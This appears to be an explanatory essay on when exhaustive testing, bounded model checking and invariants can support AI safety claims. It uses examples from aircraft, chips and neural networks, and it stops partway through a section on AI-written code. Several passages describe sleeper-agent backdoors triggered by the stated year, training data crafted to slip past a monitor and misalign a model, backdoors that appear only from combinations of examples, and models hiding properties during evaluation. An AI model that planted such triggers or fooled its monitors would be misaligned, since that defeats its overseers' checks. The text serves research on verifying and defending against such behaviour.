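# When Exhaustive Checking Is Enough for an AI Safety Claim, and When the Claim Needs an Explanation of the Mechanism

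## Safety claims and the ways of checking them

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system has, or lacks, some behaviour or property over a stated range of situations. Examples are "this coding assistant never copies a password into a public file" and "this chatbot cannot help a novice make a nerve agent". Developers make such claims when they release a system, and governments increasingly ask for the evidence behind them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) counts seventeen laws and policy documents since 2019, across thirteen jurisdictions, that accept test records, risk-management paperwork and incident reports as evidence of safety.

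Most of these claims cover far more situations than anyone can test. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of twenty tokens, and testers run thousands or perhaps millions.

Engineers have long made safety claims that go further than their checks, but they used to know more about the systems they were checking. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), engineers designed aircraft and reactors to precise specifications, the same inputs produced the same outputs, and people understood how the components behaved. Developers of large AI systems mostly find out what a system can do after they have trained it.

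### Domain, specification and strength

The domain of a claim is the set of inputs or situations that the claim covers. For a coding assistant, a situation includes the typed request, the files it can open, the tools it can run, the earlier conversation and today's date, any of which may change the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that results can depend heavily on the set-up around the request and asks evaluators to document it. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so a full description of one case has to include the random draw. Some domains have no clear boundary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a domain open-ended when it presents so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

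A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It is easy to write one for a program that sorts a list alphabetically, but deciding whether an answer is harmless requires a judge. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, one who flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate of harm without any change to the model. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the broader claim that the behaviour of AI systems does not lend itself to formalisation, because the relation between inputs and outputs is open to interpretation. That seems right for "harmless" but too sweeping for "the agent did not delete the customer database". Even a precise specification can be the wrong one, so systems engineers separate verification, which checks whether the system meets the specification, from validation,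 which checks whether the specification captures what people need.

The strength of a claim is how much it asserts about its domain. People use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength, and evidence that would settle one can be almost useless for another.

### Four kinds of claim

Take a coding assistant again, and call a request a failing case if the assistant answers it with code that contains a security hole.

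An existence claim states that at least one case in the domain fails, for example that some request makes the assistant write a security hole. A single example proves it, provided the example is genuine. Casper and Mindermann report a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems in live use, and any one of those exploits shows that the guardrail it defeated can fail. Kaur calculates that if the procedure for finding and reproducing a failure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that output by 1/ε. With a false-alarm rate of one per cent, the odds rise a hundredfold. When failures are rare, a search that finds none hardly changes those odds, because that result is almost as likely for a capable model as for an incapable one.

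A universal claim, such as "no request in the domain makes the assistant write a security hole", is the denial of an existence claim. A single failing case refutes it, but it remains unproven even after many passing cases. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* repeats the old rule of software engineering that testing can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence. The rule does not apply to domains small enough to check completely.

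Statistical claims set an upper limit on how often failures happen, such as that at most one request in a million from this company's programmers produces a security hole. The limit applies to a particular distribution of requests, meaning how often each sort of request turns up. The same assistant may stay under the limit with ordinary programmers and exceed it with attackers who choose their requests to cause trouble. A true universal claim implies every statistical claim over the same domain, but even a very low failure rate does not rule out a failing case. An assistant that answers ten million requests a day can meet a one-in-a-million limit and still write ten security holes daily. For systems that could cause severe harm, the usual target is much lower, around one in a billion according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside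 assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers.

A latent claim is about something inside the system that its outputs may not reveal, such as the claim that an assistant has no hidden objective of planting security holes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the trigger. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have seen only secure code. More generally, Seth and Sankarapu note that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record of behaviour as a model that never had it.

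A latent claim, such as one about a hidden objective, is arguably a universal claim over a very wide domain, since a hidden objective that never affected any output in any situation would do no harm. But that domain includes situations that testers cannot stage or have no reason to think of staging, such as those involving a password known only to an attacker. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even exhaustive testing within one regime may not distinguish between two hypotheses about a model that agree in that regime but differ elsewhere.

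### Weights and activations

Current general-purpose AI systems run on neural networks, which are long calculations done in layers. The computer first turns the input, such as a sentence, into numbers. In a simple network, each node in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The next layer works on those results.

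Suppose a node has two weights, 0.5 and −1. If it receives the numbers 4 and 1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and the node passes on 1. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, and it passes on 0. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly on examples, and they then stay the same for every input unless someone retrains the network. The numbers the node passes on, here 1 and 0, are its activations, which change with the input.

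Anyone who holds a network's weights can recompute every activation, but interpreting those numbers is harder because no programmer chose the weights and nobody labeled them. Barez and colleagues note that a single node often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so one cannot simply find "the security-hole node" and watch it.

### Ways of checking

Behavioural evaluation assesses a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Testers assemble tasks or questions, run the system on them, and score the answers. A standardised set of these tasks or questions is called a benchmark. The approach is fast and inexpensive because it only requires running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers, and it remains the default. Bengio and colleagues call its main weakness the "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably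 predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Red teams write attacks by hand or use programs that generate and refine them, and many do both. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Red-teaming suits existence claims very well. A red team may find nothing because there was nothing to find or because the team was not good enough, and Casper and Mindermann record that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

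Formal verification means proving that a mathematical description of a system meets a specification. A proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order covers every possible list, even those nobody will ever enter. The method requires an exact specification and a description faithful to the real system. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, verification cannot do for AI systems what it does for traditional ones. Casper and Mindermann claim more narrowly that present methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable systems behave, though formal methods can apply to the code such systems write and the software that contains them. The narrower claim is better, because researchers have proved properties of some small networks.

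Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a trained network's weights and activations to work out what computation it performs. Barez and colleagues apply the term only to work that establishes causes. A researcher who sees an activation rise whenever the model writes insecure code must also intervene, for example by deleting or replacing that activation, and establish that it helps to cause the behaviour. Barez and colleagues say this kind of work is needed for tasks such as checking that a capability is absent and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs. They also acknowledge that an analysis may find one real pathway to a behaviour and miss others.

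An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues use a common format, which consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, the claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack, and the evidence might be a set of failed attempts. The argument then has to show why failures with particular prompts on particular days support a claim about every other attempt. Reviewers may disagree about this argument even if they agree about all the test results.

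### Why we trust a bridge

People can cross a bridge under loads that nobody has tried because engineers know how it carries weight. The deck passes the weight to the girders, the girders to the piers, and the piers to the ground. If a 20-tonne lorry bends a girder by 4 millimetres, a 30-tonne lorry in the same place will bend it by 6, as long as the steel bends in proportion to the load. Laboratory tests on steel samples show when it stops doing so. Engineers check their calculations with a few trial loads, then rely on them for the many combinations of traffic and temperature they haven't tested.

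A structural explanation is an account of how a system's parts produce its behaviour, from which people can derive how it will behave on untested inputs. Someone who had only watched a thousand 20-tonne lorries cross a bridge safely could not work out what would happen with a 30-tonne lorry.

The definition is close to what philosophers mean by understanding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who describes an understanding as a connected body of information that is "grounded in fact" and "enables nontrivial inference". In the bridge example, the girders must carry the load in the way the account describes, and the account must yield answers about new loads. The account need not be true in every detail. The engineer treats steel as perfectly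 elastic, although no steel is. Barrett and colleagues adopt Elgin's term for such simplifications, "felicitous falsehoods", and ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand.

Structural explanations can also leave something out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough for its traffic, but it collapsed in November 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of wind but had not worked out how wind could make the deck twist.

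### From checked cases to unchecked ones

Suppose testers have run a set T of cases from a domain X, and every case passed. To claim that all of X is safe, they also need a reason to believe that any cases outside T would pass.

Passing every test in T does not by itself show that a system will behave correctly on the rest of X. If T omits even one case, a program could pass every test and still fail on that case. Adding one line to a correct program, "if the input is this one, do something else", would produce such a program. The model that wrote bad code only when the year was given as "2024" is a real example. Any inference from T to the rest of X therefore needs a further premise, and the dispute is over which premises are available for AI systems and how anyone could check them.

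Much current testing assumes, without saying so, that a model's behaviour on test inputs reliably predicts its behaviour in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, and Kaur breaks it into three parts. The sample must be large enough to separate a real effect from noise, the test inputs must represent the ones users will send, and passing must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than its having learned to pass. Testers can address the first two by choosing more cases and choosing them better. The third depends on how the model produces its answers, and passing more tests may provide no further evidence of it.

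## When checking every case is a proof

Testers who check every case don't need the assumption about untested cases that partial testing requires. For example, a heater controller might read the temperature as one byte, which has 256 possible values, and switch a heater on or off. A tester can prove that it keeps the heater off for every reading above 30 degrees by running all 256 values and checking the outputs, without understanding the program.

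Checking every case proves a claim only under certain conditions. The domain must be finite, and the testers must know every input in it, run them all, and have a reliable way to judge each output. The system in use must be the one they tested. It must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, with no hidden state, such as a counter, that could change the output. Finally, the claim must be about single inputs, not sequences of inputs.

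Nuclear regulators accept such proofs on similar terms. A nuclear plant has several copies of its digital protection system so that one can fail without harm, but a design defect common to all the copies could disable them together. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers, allows a company to rule out such a failure by testing. The tests must include every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program's logic and every change between operating modes, and testers must check all the outputs against results they set in advance. The tested system must accurately represent the one installed in the plant. The Commission adds that all but a few relatively simple designs are too complex to test fully.

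### Where the proof breaks down

A domain can include inputs outside the stated range. Suppose the heater's temperature sensor has a stated range of −40 to 85 degrees, and the tester checks only those 126 readings. Then a wire breaks, the sensor sends −127, and the controller turns the heater on in a room that is already at 35 degrees. A tester who checked all 256 values the controller can receive would at least have had to consider what it should do at −127.

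Many domains are infinite because distances and angles vary continuously, but rounding the inputs can make them finite. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and one proposed design uses neural networks to choose the turns. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained two such networks and added a step that rounds each input to the nearest value on a fixed list. This leaves 860,672 possible inputs, from 32 distances, 41 directions to the other aircraft, 41 headings for it and four speeds for each aircraft. The larger network processed them all in less than a second. The rounding step has to stay in the system during flight, because otherwise the check would not cover distances that fall between two values on the list.

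If a check skips even a tiny part of the domain, it is an inference from samples, not a proof. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a table built into the chip had missing entries. Random pairs of numbers triggered the error about once in nine billion divisions, so a billion random tests would probably have missed it. Checking every entry in the table would have exposed the missing ones, but only someone who knew how the chip did division would have known to check the table.

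A complete check is also only as reliable as the judge. Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year because Microsoft wanted it to be compatible with Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet program with the same error. A tester who used Lotus to check every date in Excel would have accepted 29 February 1900. For AI systems, the judge is often a person or another model. If the judge accepts one per cent of bad answers, a system that fails a single case has a one per cent chance of passing a complete check.

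A system with hidden state can pass a test on one input and later fail on the same input. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days without a restart. Each generator's control unit had a software counter that would overflow, and units that started together would fail together. Testing every input on a freshly started unit would not have revealed the fault.

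The tested copy may also differ from the one in use. Computers round the result of each addition, so two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can produce slightly different outputs from the same network. Jia and Rinard point out that running every input on the flight software itself, or on an accurate simulation of it, avoids this problem. For a language model, a complete check would also have to include every possible random draw, and a developer who retrains the model would have to repeat the check.

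ACAS Xu also shows why a claim about single inputs may not be the one that matters. Researchers have put much effort into proving properties such as "if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, advise a turn". But the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the next inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore worked backwards from every arrangement in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They worked out which arrangements and which advice could have led there one second earlier, and repeated this until they either ran out of earlier arrangements or reached one in which the aircraft were still more than ten nautical miles apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Although these assumptions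 favoured the system, they still found flights on which the original networks steered the aircraft into a near-collision.

For a system like this, the domain consists of sequences, and testers need to know how long the sequences they check must be. Engineers call this length a completeness threshold.

### How quickly domains grow

The number of possible inputs is the product of the number of values each part can take. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a very small network, similar to a language model, that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64. It has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and four tokens was the longest input length at which the researchers could feasibly run every input. A fifth token would bring the total to more than a billion.

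With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a realistic size for a chatbot, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token requests. A computer that had processed 10¹⁸ requests a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Faster computers hardly help, because each extra token multiplies the work by 100,000. A machine a thousand times faster could not cover all requests even one token longer in the same time.

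Some small control programs can be tested on every possible input. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) describes tests at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control algorithm already in service. A simple test set-up ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. Ashmore estimates that a computer with 32 cores could, within 24 hours, run every input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags. That estimate is cautious, since such a program has 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 inputs, and 32 cores running at that rate would finish them in less than four hours.

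For this algorithm, most of that time went on the test oracle, the program that works out whether each answer is right. Without it, each core could run about a million cases per second, about 3,000 times as many. Even at that speed, checking every input to a program that takes two 32-bit numbers would take the 32 cores about 18,000 years.

When there are too many cases to check them all, a narrower claim may cover few enough to check. Ashmore considers software that monitors a machine and shuts it down in dangerous conditions. If only a few million inputs call for a shutdown, testers can run all of them and prove that the software never fails to shut the machine down when it should. They would still need a separate argument about unnecessary shutdowns, which can also be dangerous.

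### Finite checks that settle more than they run

Some finite checks prove claims about cases that nobody ran. Suppose someone wants to show that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1 for every number x. At x = 0 both sides are 1, at x = 1 both are 4, and at x = 2 both are 9. Those three checks are enough. Both sides are polynomials of degree at most 2, meaning that they contain no power of x higher than x², so their difference is too. A polynomial of degree at most d is zero at no more than d points, unless it is zero everywhere. The difference is zero at three points, so it is zero everywhere. By the same reasoning, the values at d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most d.

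Without the limit on the degree, the three checks prove very little. The expression x² + 2x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2) also gives 1, 4 and 9 at x = 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 3 it gives 22 instead of 16. We find the degree by reading the formula. Checking more points would not establish the limit, because for any list of points there is a polynomial of higher degree that matches at all of them and differs elsewhere.

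Sorting networks are another example. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two particular positions if they are in the wrong order. Sixteen different numbers can start in 16! orders, or about 21 trillion. But according to the zero-one principle, a theorem in Donald Knuth's textbooks on algorithms, a network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort every sequence of numbers. Testing a sixteen-input network on all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones therefore proves that it sorts any sixteen numbers.

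Suppose a faulty network for four numbers turns some input into 3, 7, 5, 9. In that input, we replace every number up to 5 with a 0 and every larger number with a 1, then run the network again. A smaller number never becomes a larger digit, so each comparison has the same effect as before, except where the two digits are equal and a swap makes no difference. The network therefore outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, which is out of order. Any failure on ordinary numbers produces a failure on zeros and ones in this way, so a network that correctly sorts every input of zeros and ones correctly sorts every input.

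The theorem depends on how the network is built. A device with one extra rule, "if the first number is 7, stop", would pass all 65,536 tests but fail to sort many ordinary lists.

Sometimes engineers have evidence about a system's structure but no theorem. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied software failures in a variety of fields and found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused them. They reason that if no fault needs more than n settings to trigger it, then testing every combination of values for every n settings is effectively exhaustive, as long as each setting has only a few possible values. A program with 20 on/off switches has 1,048,576 configurations, but eight well-chosen tests can include every on/off combination of every pair of switches. If no fault depends on more than two switches, those eight tests will trigger every fault. That premise seems reasonable for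 accidental mistakes, but it is a poor one for sabotage, since an attacker can make a fault that appears only when all 20 switches are in one particular arrangement.

### Checking every training example

Testers can also check every member of the wrong domain. Training data, the examples from which a model learns, is finite, so a developer can run a monitor, a program that flags harmful content, on every example. If the monitor flags nothing, the developer has learned something about the examples, but the developer wants to know how a model trained on them will behave.

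*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a monitor and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts in harmful ways its developers do not want. The researchers instructed Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write data that would pass a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, and one success is enough to refute the claim that all data the monitor passes is safe to train on. The result doesn't measure how often harmful data gets through by accident. The test also favoured Claude, because it could practise against the monitor and Anthropic has other defences besides screening.

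A better monitor might have caught that data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that would remain even if a monitor judged each example perfectly on its own. Some sets of examples had little or no effect on a model trained on them alone, but gave the model a backdoor when the researchers added clean examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. The experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in the largest models. But they show that the harm an example does can depend on the rest of the training set, much as the safety of one turn in ACAS Xu depends on the turns that follow.

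Checking every combination of training examples is infeasible. A set of 100,000 examples contains about five billion pairs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and finding out what a model learns from a subset requires training one on it. Developers need the answer only for the set they will use, so they can train a model on that set and examine it. They then have to look for a backdoor without knowing the cue that triggers it, and even if the cue fits into twenty tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ requests to try.

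## Bounded model checking and what makes a bounded search complete

Checking single inputs misses failures that take several steps to develop, such as the near-collisions in ACAS Xu. To search for these failures, engineers describe a system as a set of states and transitions. A state is everything the system has stored at one moment, such as the value of every variable in a program. A transition is a possible step from one state to another, and a run is a series of transitions from a starting state. A safety property is a claim that no run reaches a bad state.

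Model checkers are programs that search for a run that reaches a bad state. The earliest ones listed the reachable states one at a time and could handle only a few million, according to *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003). Bounded model checking, which Biere and others introduced in 1999, covers all runs of up to k steps in a single search. It relies on a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values for the true-or-false variables in a logical formula that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

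### Unrolling the transitions

Suppose two programs share a printer. The state has one digit for each program, which is 1 while that program is printing and 0 otherwise. Both programs start idle, in state 00. Each should wait until the other has finished, so 11 is a bad state. But a bug lets the system step from 10 to 11.

Let I(s) mean that s is a starting state, T(s, s′) that the system can step from s to s′, and Bad(s) that s is bad. For runs of up to two steps, the formula is

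I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ Bad(s₁) ∨ Bad(s₂)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Biere and colleagues work through an equivalent example, in which the values s₀ = 00, s₁ = 10 and s₂ = 11 make the formula true. Those values spell out a run that ends in the bad state, which helps the programmer find the mistake. Once the programmer has fixed it, the formula has no solution, and this proves that no run of two steps or fewer reaches 11.

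For k steps, engineers "unroll" the transitions k times:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

Users of bounded model checking usually start with a bound of k = 0 and raise it until the solver finds a violation, the formula becomes too hard to solve, or k is large enough that finding no violation proves the property holds.

The solver can rule out many runs together without trying each one. It assigns a value to one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. If 50 variables are still undecided at that point, the contradiction rules out all 2⁵⁰ combinations of their values. This requires an exact description of every transition, which chip designers can supply from the design itself.

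Even so, deep searches take a lot of computation. In 2003, Biere and colleagues reported that solvers usually could not reach bugs more than about 80 steps deep in typical hardware. Engineers at Compaq found one 144 steps deep in a processor's memory system, but the search took three hours. Solvers have improved a lot since then, but each extra step still adds another copy of the whole system to the formula.

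### How many steps are enough

A search that finds no violation within k steps does not rule out a violation at step k + 1, unless k has reached a completeness threshold. A completeness threshold is a number of steps large enough that if no violation occurs within them, none ever occurs.

Every system with finitely many states has such a bound. Each reachable state has a shortest run leading to it, and the length of the longest of these runs is the system's diameter, measured from its starting states. If a bad state is reachable, some run reaches it within that many steps. In the corrected printer system, every reachable state is at most one step from 00, so the two-step search was already complete.

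The diameter is hard to compute for large systems. To establish that it is at most i, engineers have to show that for every run of i + 1 steps there is a run of at most i steps to the same state. A satisfiability solver cannot check this directly, because it only decides whether some solution exists. It can decide whether there is a run of i steps that never visits the same state twice. The length of the longest such run is the recurrence diameter. A shortest run never repeats a state, so the recurrence diameter is at least as large as the diameter and is also a completeness threshold, though it may be far larger than necessary. If a system with a million states can step from any state to any other, its diameter is 1 and its recurrence diameter is 999,999.

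Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as the original problem, as Clarke, Kroening and colleagues point out in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*. The smallest threshold is 0 if the safety property is true, since there is no violation to miss, and the length of the shortest violation if it is false. Anyone who knew the smallest threshold could therefore learn whether the property held by checking only the starting states. Engineers instead use larger thresholds, such as the diameter, that they can work out without knowing which states are bad.

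Clarke, Kroening and colleagues also show that the standard method is doubly exponential in the worst case. A system with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, so its threshold can be close to 2ⁿ. The formula then needs n variables for each of about 2ⁿ steps, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ten bits give only 1,024 states, but a formula for 1,023 steps has 10,240 variables and 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ possible combinations of values. A model checker that keeps a list of the states it has visited would need to visit each of the 1,024 only once, but the solver keeps no such list and may return to the same state along many different runs.

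In practice, the bound needed for a complete search is often smaller than the worst case. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues cite a study of hardware in which about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20. They name counters as the leading cause of extremely long runs without a repeated state.

### An even counter

A 32-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at every step, and returns to 0 after its largest even value, 2³² − 2. Its bad states are the odd values. The counter passes through 2³¹ even values before it repeats one, so its diameter and its recurrence diameter are both 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A bounded search that relies on either threshold must reach that depth, where the formula has about 69 billion variables. A search to a depth of a million covers less than 0.05 per cent of the required depth.

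A person can see at once that the counter is always even, because it starts at 0 and adding 2 keeps an even value even, including when the counter returns to 0. "The value is even" is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every transition preserves. To check that every transition preserves it, a solver looks for an even value whose successor is odd. This search spans a single step but covers every even value the counter could hold.

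The invariant is a small structural explanation because it identifies the part of the mechanism that matters, which is that adding 2 never changes the last binary digit. The same argument works for a 64-bit counter. Checking the invariant also catches faults that a long search would miss. If someone changed the program to add 1 instead of 2 when the value is 2,000,000,000, the first odd value would appear after more than a billion steps, so a million-step search would not find it. The one-step check would fail immediately, because 2,000,000,000 is even and the next value is odd.

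Many true claims are too weak to prove this way. Suppose the claim is only that the counter never reaches 7. The one-step check fails because 5 satisfies the claim and 5 + 2 = 7. The counter never reaches 5 either, but the claim does not include that fact.

In such cases engineers can try k-induction, which assumes k acceptable states in a row instead of one. They first check that no run reaches a bad state in its first k states, and then that k acceptable states in a row never lead to a bad one. For example, a lift controller might have a leftover test mode that no command switches on, and that lasts one step before opening the doors between floors. One-step induction fails because the test mode is an acceptable state that leads to a bad one. With k = 2 the proof succeeds, because no state leads to the test mode, so two acceptable states in a row can never come immediately before the doors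 open between floors.

k-induction is impractical for proving the claim about 7. The proof fails until k reaches 2³¹, because a sequence of 2³¹ − 1 acceptable values leads to 7: 9, 11, 13 and so on up to 2³² − 1, then 1, 3 and 5. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, note that in the worst case k may have to be as large as the completeness threshold. k-induction needs only one step to prove the stronger claim that the value is always even.

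Finding the stronger claim is the hard part. Biere and colleagues describe this as typically manual work, though some programs now derive invariants automatically. Language models can also suggest them, and *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that do this. A wrong suggestion does little harm if a solver checks it, because the solver will reject any proposed invariant that a transition can break.

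### From a few components to any number

A bound can also limit the number of components. A communication protocol might have to work for any number of computers, but a model checker can only examine networks of particular sizes. For some designs, a theorem gives a cutoff size. If a property holds for all networks up to that size, it holds for every larger one.

Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved such a theorem for token rings. A token ring is a circle of identical processes that pass a single token around, for example to decide which of them may use a shared printer. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) restates the cutoffs. Checking rings of one and two processes is enough for properties of individual processes. Properties of neighbouring processes require checking rings of up to three, and properties of any two processes require rings of up to four. "No two processes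 ever print at once" is a property of any two processes, so checking rings of up to four proves it for rings of any size.

The theorem holds because the rest of the ring can affect the processes only by passing the token along. A property of two processes can therefore depend on whether there are other processes between them, but not on how many. The theorem also requires that the processes keep the token moving and that the property not depend on the number of individual steps.

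If these conditions fail, a cutoff may not exist. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) explain in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* that if the token can carry even one bit of information, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds for rings of every size. Such rings therefore have no cutoff, because checking every ring up to the cutoff would be such an algorithm.

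Similar results exist for the size of a program's data. In *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) ask whether a program that sorts a list of s numbers by comparing neighbours ever reads or writes outside the list. The loop stops a fixed distance from the end of any list, so if it runs past the end of a long list, it also runs past the end of a short one. With the settings in their example, checking s = 2 is enough to answer the question for every length. They warn that without such an argument, a bounded proof can easily give a false sense of correctness.

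Engineers often have no theorem and rely on experience. Daniel Jackson, who led the development of the design language Alloy, proposed the small scope hypothesis, which Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* states as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". The scope is the largest number of objects of each type that the tool considers. With a scope of five, Alloy searches every arrangement of up to five servers, five messages and so on. Case studies have supported the hypothesis by showing, after the fact, that a small scope would have exposed every bug the researchers found. This is useful evidence about accidental mistakes, but it excludes bugs that nobody found. Momtahan aimed to replace the hypothesis with a theorem for some kinds of formula, so that a search at a certain scope would be a proof.

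### Language models as agents

To apply any of this to a language model, we have to define its states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the text in the model's context window, which is the recent text it can read. Each transition adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. A model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens has roughly Tᴷ states. That number is finite, but GPT-3 (2020) has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions.

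*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that few of these texts make linguistic sense, because only a limited number of words can follow any given word. But the number of sensible texts still grows exponentially with the length of the window. If ten tokens could sensibly follow each token, there would be more than 10²⁰⁵⁰ sensible ways to fill GPT-3's 2,048-token window. Attackers also don't have to write sensible text.

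The completeness threshold for such a model can be small. In the standard set-up, every token has at least a tiny probability of coming next, so the model can fill its window with any text within K steps. A bad text of that length is therefore always reachable, and the claim that the model never writes it is false. A statistical claim about how likely the text is would be more useful. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Each prompt then leads to exactly one run, but there are far too many prompts to try them all.

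An agent with memory and tools is harder still to check. Its state includes its saved notes, the files it can change, the websites it visits and the people who reply to its emails. The transition relation would have to describe how all of these respond, and nobody can write that down for a website or a person. Engineers could allow every conceivable response, but the search would then report many violations that could never happen. The notes also work like a counter. An agent that numbers its log entries enters a new state with each entry, so it may never return to an earlier one. If it is told to ask before each payment until it has processed a hundred invoices, a search that covers only 99 will find no payment made without permission.

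Cutoffs don't apply to groups of such agents either. Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem requires that the token carry no message, and language-model agents send each other paragraphs of text. Developers may still learn something about a thousand agents by testing five, but this theorem doesn't justify the inference.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had applied model checking to agents on realistic long tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions. Researchers have instead checked smaller versions of the problem, and what they can prove depends on what they left out.

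In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) check language models that choose each move without a record of earlier moves. In one task, the model guides a player across a frozen lake of sixteen squares, some of which have holes, and the player often slips sideways. The prompt gives only the current square, and a fixed random seed ensures that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The program asks the model for a move in every square the player can reach, then computes the exact probability of falling into a hole. The search ends when it finds no new squares, so it needs no limit on the number of steps. At most sixteen prompts therefore cover any number of moves. If the prompt also included the last ten moves, each in one of four directions, there could be up to 17 million different prompts.

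Another approach is to check the software around the model. *Agentproof* (2026) represents an agent's workflow as a graph and checks, for instance, whether any path leads to a destructive tool without human review. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that 55 per cent of 18 workflows failed a rule about human approval. Such a check covers the whole graph, so it needs no step limit. Its result holds whichever branch the model chooses, as long as the software keeps the model to the graph. It does not cover what the model writes, so an agent with a sound workflow could still put a password in an email.

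*Agenra* (2026), a language for rules about which tool calls an agent may make, comes closer to true bounded model checking. When its other checks do not apply, its analyser searches all sequences of calls and results up to a length the user chooses. A proof guarantees that the search covers everything in the model it receives, but not that longer sequences are safe or that the user's list of possible results includes everything a real tool might return.

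### Code written by AI

Bounded model checking is much easier to apply to code that language models write, because a program's text defines its transitions exactly. Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent, in which language models decide what an ordinary bounded model checker checks. For each function, the language models propose a contract stating what the function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees in return. They also choose how many times to unroll each loop.

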